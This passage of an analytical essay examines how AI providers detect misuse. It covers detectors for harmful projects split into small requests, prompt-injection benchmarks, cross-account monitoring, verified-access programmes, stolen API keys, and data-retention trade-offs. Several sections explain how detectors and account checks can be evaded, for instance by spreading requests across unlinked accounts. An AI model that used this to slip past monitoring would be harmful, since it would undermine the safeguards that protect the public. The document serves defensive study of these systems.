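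Adding harmless sessions to harmful histories had little effect on the F1 scores. This shows that Magnet can still detect a harmful project when it is mixed with ordinary conversations. It doesn't show whether ordinary conversations could cause Magnet to flag an honest customer.

### Capability or intent

The two researchers think a detector should track what a customer has obtained, which they call capability, separately from what the customer seems to want, which they call intent. Anyone can say that a request is for a class project, and a detector that relies on stated purpose may classify the request as harmless. The model's answer is harder to disguise, because code that sends email does the same thing whatever reason the user gave.

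An October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues provides some support for focusing on what a model does, though it tests single conversations instead of accounts. It contains about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and web search. In some, the user splits a harmful project into smaller requests. In others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through an email or web page (prompt injection). The user may have done nothing wrong in these cases, so knowing the user's purpose doesn't help.

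The researchers paired 582 harmful split projects with 583 harmless ones, and made another version of the harmful conversations with harmless requests mixed in. They also created 1,644 "refusal twins", which begin exactly like a harmful conversation but end with the agent refusing to continue. A detector that reacts only to alarming words should struggle to tell a refusal twin from its harmful counterpart.

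The table compares three of the benchmark's 17 detector configurations. All three use the same model. For split projects, the researchers allowed each configuration to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the detector reads and judges | Split projects caught | Split projects flagged at the right time | AUC for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message, judging the action | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
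| Whole conversation, judging the combined purpose of the tasks | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation, judging the latest action | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |

Earlier messages clearly helped. The detector that judged actions caught 94% of split projects with them and 78% without them. Judging the action worked for both split projects and prompt injection, but judging the purpose of the tasks worked well only for split projects and was close to guessing for prompt injection.

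"The right time" means between the agent's first commitment to do something harmful and the step that completes the project. With this model, even the best configuration flagged only half the split projects within that period. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may still prevent harm, but it gives a reviewer less evidence that anything is wrong.

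Even detectors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of the refusal twins on most models, although the agent in those twins had refused at the first harmful step. The detectors were apparently reacting partly to how the request sounded. The tests are also limited because a single model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and because a provider could hardly interrupt 10% of harmless conversations.

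Tracking capability is therefore useful, but it doesn't show intent. Suppose a developer is building a website for a tennis club. She needs a login form, a password-reset email template, and instructions for putting the site online. A phishing project can require the same kinds of components, so if Magnet read only the answers she received, her merged row could be identical to a fraudster's. Her other sessions might mention court bookings and membership fees, which are evidence of her purpose, but Magnet doesn't use that evidence. None of the test cases was designed to represent someone like her.

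In the blocking rule, a complete set of components mainly helps to estimate *H*, the harm a customer could do with the answers. It partly solves the problem of a project split into twenty requests, where *H* looks tiny for each one. It is less useful for estimating *p*, the probability that the customer means harm, unless honest people rarely need the whole set. Website developers often need it, so the developer's merged row would be poor evidence against her. For the venom researchers in Anthropic's report, a complete set might confirm a dangerous capability that the company already knew about but leave their purpose unclear.

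*Magnet* partly accepts this and recommends using intent as a separate signal, with each organisation deciding how much weight to give it. That seems sensible, but the paper's experiment doesn't measure how well the two signals work together.

Magnet also depends on experts describing a harmful project before anyone attempts it. If they haven't thought of a project, there is no list of its components, however many sessions the provider keeps. The deceptive dating apps would be hard to detect even with a list, because their software could look like that of an honest companion app.

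### When one person uses several accounts

The Magnet test relies on each person using only one account. If the harmful components in the example came from three accounts, each account would have a short row and none would reach four. The researchers suggest looking for other links between accounts, such as shared payment details, devices or internet addresses.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a detector that needs no such link. It groups each request with similar requests from any account. When suspicious requests accumulate in a group, or a new request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads related requests together. About 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay because it doesn't need this second check.

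The researchers hid hacking projects among harmless conversations. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new detector caught between 81% and 87% of the projects and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard detector, which judged one conversation at a time, caught 75% of the projects and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the new detector caught 66% of the projects and the standard one caught 55%, and each refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

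This is an improvement, but at that rate a provider would wrongly interrupt about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. A project counted as caught if the detector blocked any of its requests, even if others had already succeeded. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic increased, and real services may have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

In a separate exercise, six people spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the detector. The detector also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused similar wording after switching accounts. Looking across accounts can help even when nobody has split a project, but it works best against people who repeat themselves.

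Similar requests may also come from unrelated honest people. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested this with 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. Several detectors recognised a component well, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 against unrelated traffic, but none could reliably detect whether the person asking for it was collecting the rest of a harmful project. This is partly because the researchers deliberately made the harmful and honest requests interchangeable. The result doesn't show how often real requests are this similar.

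They then tested a detector that always correctly identified which component each request would provide. With one record for all users, it stopped every harmful task but blocked about 22% of the honest requests for those components. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests, but it stopped no harmful tasks if every harmful request came from a new account. A better language model wouldn't remove this trade-off, since the detector already identified every component correctly.

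Practical detectors did much worse. The researchers allowed them to block at most 1% of honest requests for the components and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the best detector within both limits stopped only about 2% of harmful tasks on the first attempt. Even this test included no one like the tennis club's developer, because none of its honest users needed every component of a harmful task.

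For comparison, Sun and colleagues considered an ideal detector that knows which answers reach the same person. In a test where no honest person needs a complete set of answers, it would stop every harmful task without blocking any honest requests. The text of the requests doesn't show which answers reach the same person, so the researchers suggest more reliable ways to link accounts, payment or reputation checks, and limits on what customers can do with the answers.

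## Verified access and account review

Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of what Sun and colleagues suggest. They check who certain customers are before giving them sensitive capabilities, and they keep many customers' calls for a while to compare them. The provider then knows who is asking and what the same account asked earlier, which can be more useful than reading one request more closely.

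### Who qualifies and for what

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that the organisations behind important software could find its flaws before attackers did. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. That month, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

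Anthropic had little need to verify Apple's identity, but checking unknown applicants takes more work. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have programmes that such applicants can apply to. The table is based mainly on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme.

| Programme | Who can apply | What the company checks | What customers can then do |
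|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, login security, a description of the work | Analyse malware, respond to attacks, confirm that flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also staff background checks and evidence of professional testing | Carry out authorised break-in tests and write attack tools |
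| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Test systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity, trustworthiness and intended use | Get fewer refusals from some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | The same factors, with a separate approval | Get fewer refusals from the newest models and use special cyber models |
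| Anthropic, life sciences | Life science professionals | Vetting developed with the US government | Use Mythos models for professional biology |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and whether the research fits the institution's mission | Use OpenAI's main models for the research they described |

OpenAI also has a less restricted service for selected institutions. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* mentions biosafety and security controls among the things OpenAI considers.

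Many of these checks concern competence and good standing, and they don't show what an applicant will do later. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can submit an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.

A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement is more relevant to the spies who told Claude they were security testers. Anthropic doesn't say that it checks each approval, so a team could still lie about having one, though it would have to do so under a registered company's name.

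The companies also try to prevent verified customers from passing their access on. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or build it into a product for outsiders. Anthropic lets a security firm use Claude on a client's behalf after a separate approval, as long as the client never prompts the model. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that outsiders can prompt. With such a product, Anthropic would have verified the firm but not the people using the model.

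Approval doesn't remove all the safeguards. Anthropic's security programme relaxes only the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and it generally requires customers to let it store their calls. OpenAI's reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. In biology, OpenAI leaves part of the monitoring to the customer, who must name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

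### What a check changes

A check lowers *p*, the probability in the blocking rule that a sender means harm. As an invented example, suppose a million people want help with attack techniques and 1,000 of them mean harm. A verification programme admits 60% of the honest people and 3% of those who mean harm.

| | Mean harm | Honest | Share who mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
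| Admitted | 30 | 599,400 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Not admitted | 970 | 399,600 | about 1 in 413 |

The provider can now give the admitted group answers that would be too risky to give everyone, because a refusal would have to prevent about 20 times as much harm to be worthwhile. But the 30 harmful people who got in can do more damage than before, since the model refuses fewer of their requests.

An identity check can't detect someone who starts misusing the model later, which is a reason to keep monitoring verified accounts. Monitoring alone, however, may reveal misuse without showing who was responsible. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biology models, therefore combines verification with checks on answers and on patterns of behaviour. It borrows the idea from banks, which identify customers when they open an account and then monitor their transactions.

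### When the account no longer identifies the person

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes thieves who used other companies' access to AI models. Software identifies itself to a model with an API key, much like a password. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, obtained a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Another operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys developers had left in the code.

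A call made with a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner. If the owner is a verified security firm, the thief also gets the firm's reduced safeguards. Anthropic requires customers with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. A seven-day key would have cut the thief's access from three weeks to one at most, but a week is still plenty of time. In one breach, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

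OpenAI has also tightened the rules for individuals, giving existing Daybreak users until 1 October 2026 to complete its identity and login requirements, which include a physical security key. These requirements protect against someone who steals a password, but not against an account holder who lends out the account.

Resellers make a business of giving other people access through their accounts. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account, so Anthropic would have learned nothing about the scientist by checking the account holder's passport. According to Anthropic, companies that copy a model by collecting its answers often use thousands of fake accounts.

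An applicant with genuine credentials can still be an attacker. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also infiltrated and extorted. Defense Access is open to bounty hunters, and Anthropic accepts links to public bounty profiles as evidence. If the attacker's claim is true, a reviewer could have confirmed that the bounties were real and granted the attacker access.

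None of these cases shows a verification programme failing for Anthropic's strongest models. The report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except one case of copying. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, Mythos had few users, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected. The classifiers may also explain the result for Fable.

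### Honest people outside the programmes

In the invented example, 399,600 honest people don't get access. A provider might treat everyone outside the programme with more suspicion, since they are on average more than twice as likely to mean harm as the original million. The provider would be wrong about 412 out of every 413 of them.

Some researchers are more likely to be left out than others. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at both companies, however skilled they are. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme about background checks, misconduct policies and the separation of duties between staff, but a biologist who works alone has no staff to divide duties among. *Know Your Researcher Bio*, a hackathon paper, argues that verification burdens independent, nontraditional and poorly funded researchers most. It proposes a digital credential, so that a researcher who has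 passed one human review could show the result to an AI company or a DNA supplier without sending all her documents again. The credential would reduce paperwork but wouldn't help anyone who failed the review.

OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This is a sensible way to distribute limited access, but it measures usefulness as well as risk and probably favours large firms.

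Nationality and location can matter more than any of this. When Mythos 5.1 was released in September, only some US organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others. A virologist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't get access if she gives her real address, and if she hides it, she looks like the bird flu researcher.

This objection has limits. Customers don't need verification for ordinary secure programming. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven. The loss is greater in biology, where scientists outside the programme are still limited to weaker models, as Anthropic confirmed in August.

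### Reviewing an account without keeping its calls

A provider can compare a customer's calls over time only if it keeps records of them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when customers connect their own software to its models. These logs may contain requests, answers and classifier results. Zero data retention removes the requests and answers. The provider may still notice a customer who keeps making obviously bad requests, but it cannot later review the calls that no classifier flagged, and a harmful project carefully divided into separate requests may consist entirely of such calls.

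Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a simpler example, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one will work. The variations are easy to recognise side by side, so thirty days of records would reveal them. Those records wouldn't help against someone who asks one question every five weeks, because no two questions would be in them together.

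The companies' rules have changed several times this year. Anthropic's spring application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention from cyber verification. The 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5 in June applied even to customers whose data Anthropic had not previously kept. Businesses objected, and less than three months later the company dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

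OpenAI had announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, while the new system looks for patterns across interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule at the time. Anthropic presented a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September.

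In both systems, "zero retention" now means only that the provider keeps no copy of the calls. They remain in storage that the customer controls, and the provider's software can still search them for signs of misuse. OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the activity, but no text, while in the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the warning goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

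Warning the customer makes sense if someone has stolen its key or an employee is misusing the account, but much less sense if the whole organisation is involved. Under such a system, the design bureau in Moscow would have received the warnings about its own purchases. Anthropic developed the system with large banks and other established companies, which are unlikely to be fronts for arms buyers, so deciding who may use it is an important safeguard in itself.

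OpenAI's signal lets the company act against a guilty customer, but a category is weak evidence. If the category is phishing, OpenAI can't read the messages to check whether they belong to a training course for office staff, though the customer can share them in an appeal. OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers to investigate severe risks, but it must first notify them in writing, which alerts a guilty customer to its suspicion.

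The new arrangements don't yet cover everyone. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default for six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. The temporary exception for eligible businesses covers only the Fable models and internal applications, though Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar exception for some customers in the cyber programme.

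### What records cost in privacy

Nearly all users whose calls a provider keeps have done nothing wrong, and zero data retention protects their private information better than a promise not to look at stored calls.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful reason to keep personal data. It may keep only what it needs for a stated purpose, and for no longer than necessary. A company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" must weigh them against the rights of the people concerned. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate purpose, and deleting the data after 30 days helps the company's case, but it would still have to explain why it needs everybody's calls to find a few attackers. That is easier to justify for a model with exceptional hacking skills than for one that mostly rewrites emails.

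The law gives extra protection to some data, such as health data. It also distinguishes between a business that decides why to process data and a supplier that processes it for that business. A bank using Claude usually remains responsible for its clients' information. This helps explain why Anthropic's customers objected to adding another company that stores data, since they would have to notify their clients and change contracts. Some customers also hold legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain employees may read.

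Anthropic says none of its staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open flagged ones, and the company records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. These measures reduce the risk of snooping, but a hacker might still steal the conversations, or a court might order Anthropic to produce them. The same customer may also have to send a passport and a selfie for an identity check, which adds to the data collected.

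Storage under the customer's control could be a good compromise for a bank with its own cloud systems, but it isn't available to someone with an ordinary subscription to ChatGPT or Claude. The provider holds those users' conversations, and its employees may have to decide what to do about them.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. After the shooting, the company said that its abuse-detection systems had identified the account as using its models to further violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police.

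OpenAI decided not to contact the police. Its policy was to do so when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had found no credible or imminent planning. The attack was still eight months away, so OpenAI may have been right that it wasn't imminent. Its reviewers could read stored conversations, which gave them far more than one call to judge from, but the company still had to guess whether the user meant to act.

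The police had information that OpenAI couldn't see. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned to their owner. But the police couldn't see the conversations. These might have meant more to an officer who knew the family than to an OpenAI employee who knew only the account, although nobody can say whether reporting them would have prevented the shooting.

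The ban didn't help OpenAI learn more about what the user intended, and it didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account.

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa within days of the first reports. In a letter to him at the end of February, the company said it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police, so that a conversation can now justify a report even if the user doesn't mention a target, a method and a time. OpenAI said it would have reported the June account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

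OpenAI made these first changes itself, under political pressure. Canadian privacy law already allowed a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security. OpenAI could therefore legally report an emergency, but only after deciding that one existed.

### How many people to report

Before a shooting, the shooter's account is one of many that contain violent material, and some of those belong to novelists or to people frightened by their own thoughts. The company's duty to call the police is therefore less obvious than it seems afterward. OpenAI defended its caution partly by arguing that reporting too readily could distress young people and their families and invade their privacy.

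Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year for violence, and five belong to people who will attempt a mass shooting. If the provider reports all 10,000 accounts to the police, 9,995 of the reports will concern people who won't. If police spend ten hours on each report, they will spend 100,000 hours in total.

That doesn't settle the question, because the harm is so large. Let *q* be the probability that a report prevents an attack, and *C* the average cost of a mistaken report to the police and the person concerned. With *p* and *H* as in the blocking rule, reporting is worthwhile when

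*pqH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Here *p* is 1 in 2,000. If a report has a one-in-ten chance of preventing eight deaths, and the provider values each life at $10 million, the left side is $4,000. Reporting everyone is then worthwhile only if a mistaken report costs less than about $4,000.

If ten hours of police work cost $1,000, that leaves $3,000 for the harm to the person reported. A polite conversation at the door probably does less than $3,000 of harm. But officers may arrive armed to see someone in a mental health crisis, and one death in every 3,000 visits would mean more than $3,000 of harm per visit on average. Some people would also stop telling a chatbot, or perhaps anyone, about violent thoughts they have no wish to act on.

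Reviewing accounts carefully before reporting them improves these figures. If reviewers reduced the 10,000 accounts to 500 and kept four of the five future attackers, *p* would rise to 1 in 125 and the left side to $64,000. The provider could then justify reporting all 500 even if each mistake was quite costly, but it would miss one attacker. Reviewers who wait for proof of an imminent attack may miss more.

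The right threshold also depends on who receives the report. Canadian police might send someone trained in mental health, whereas police in some other countries might arrest the user for comments about the government in the conversation.
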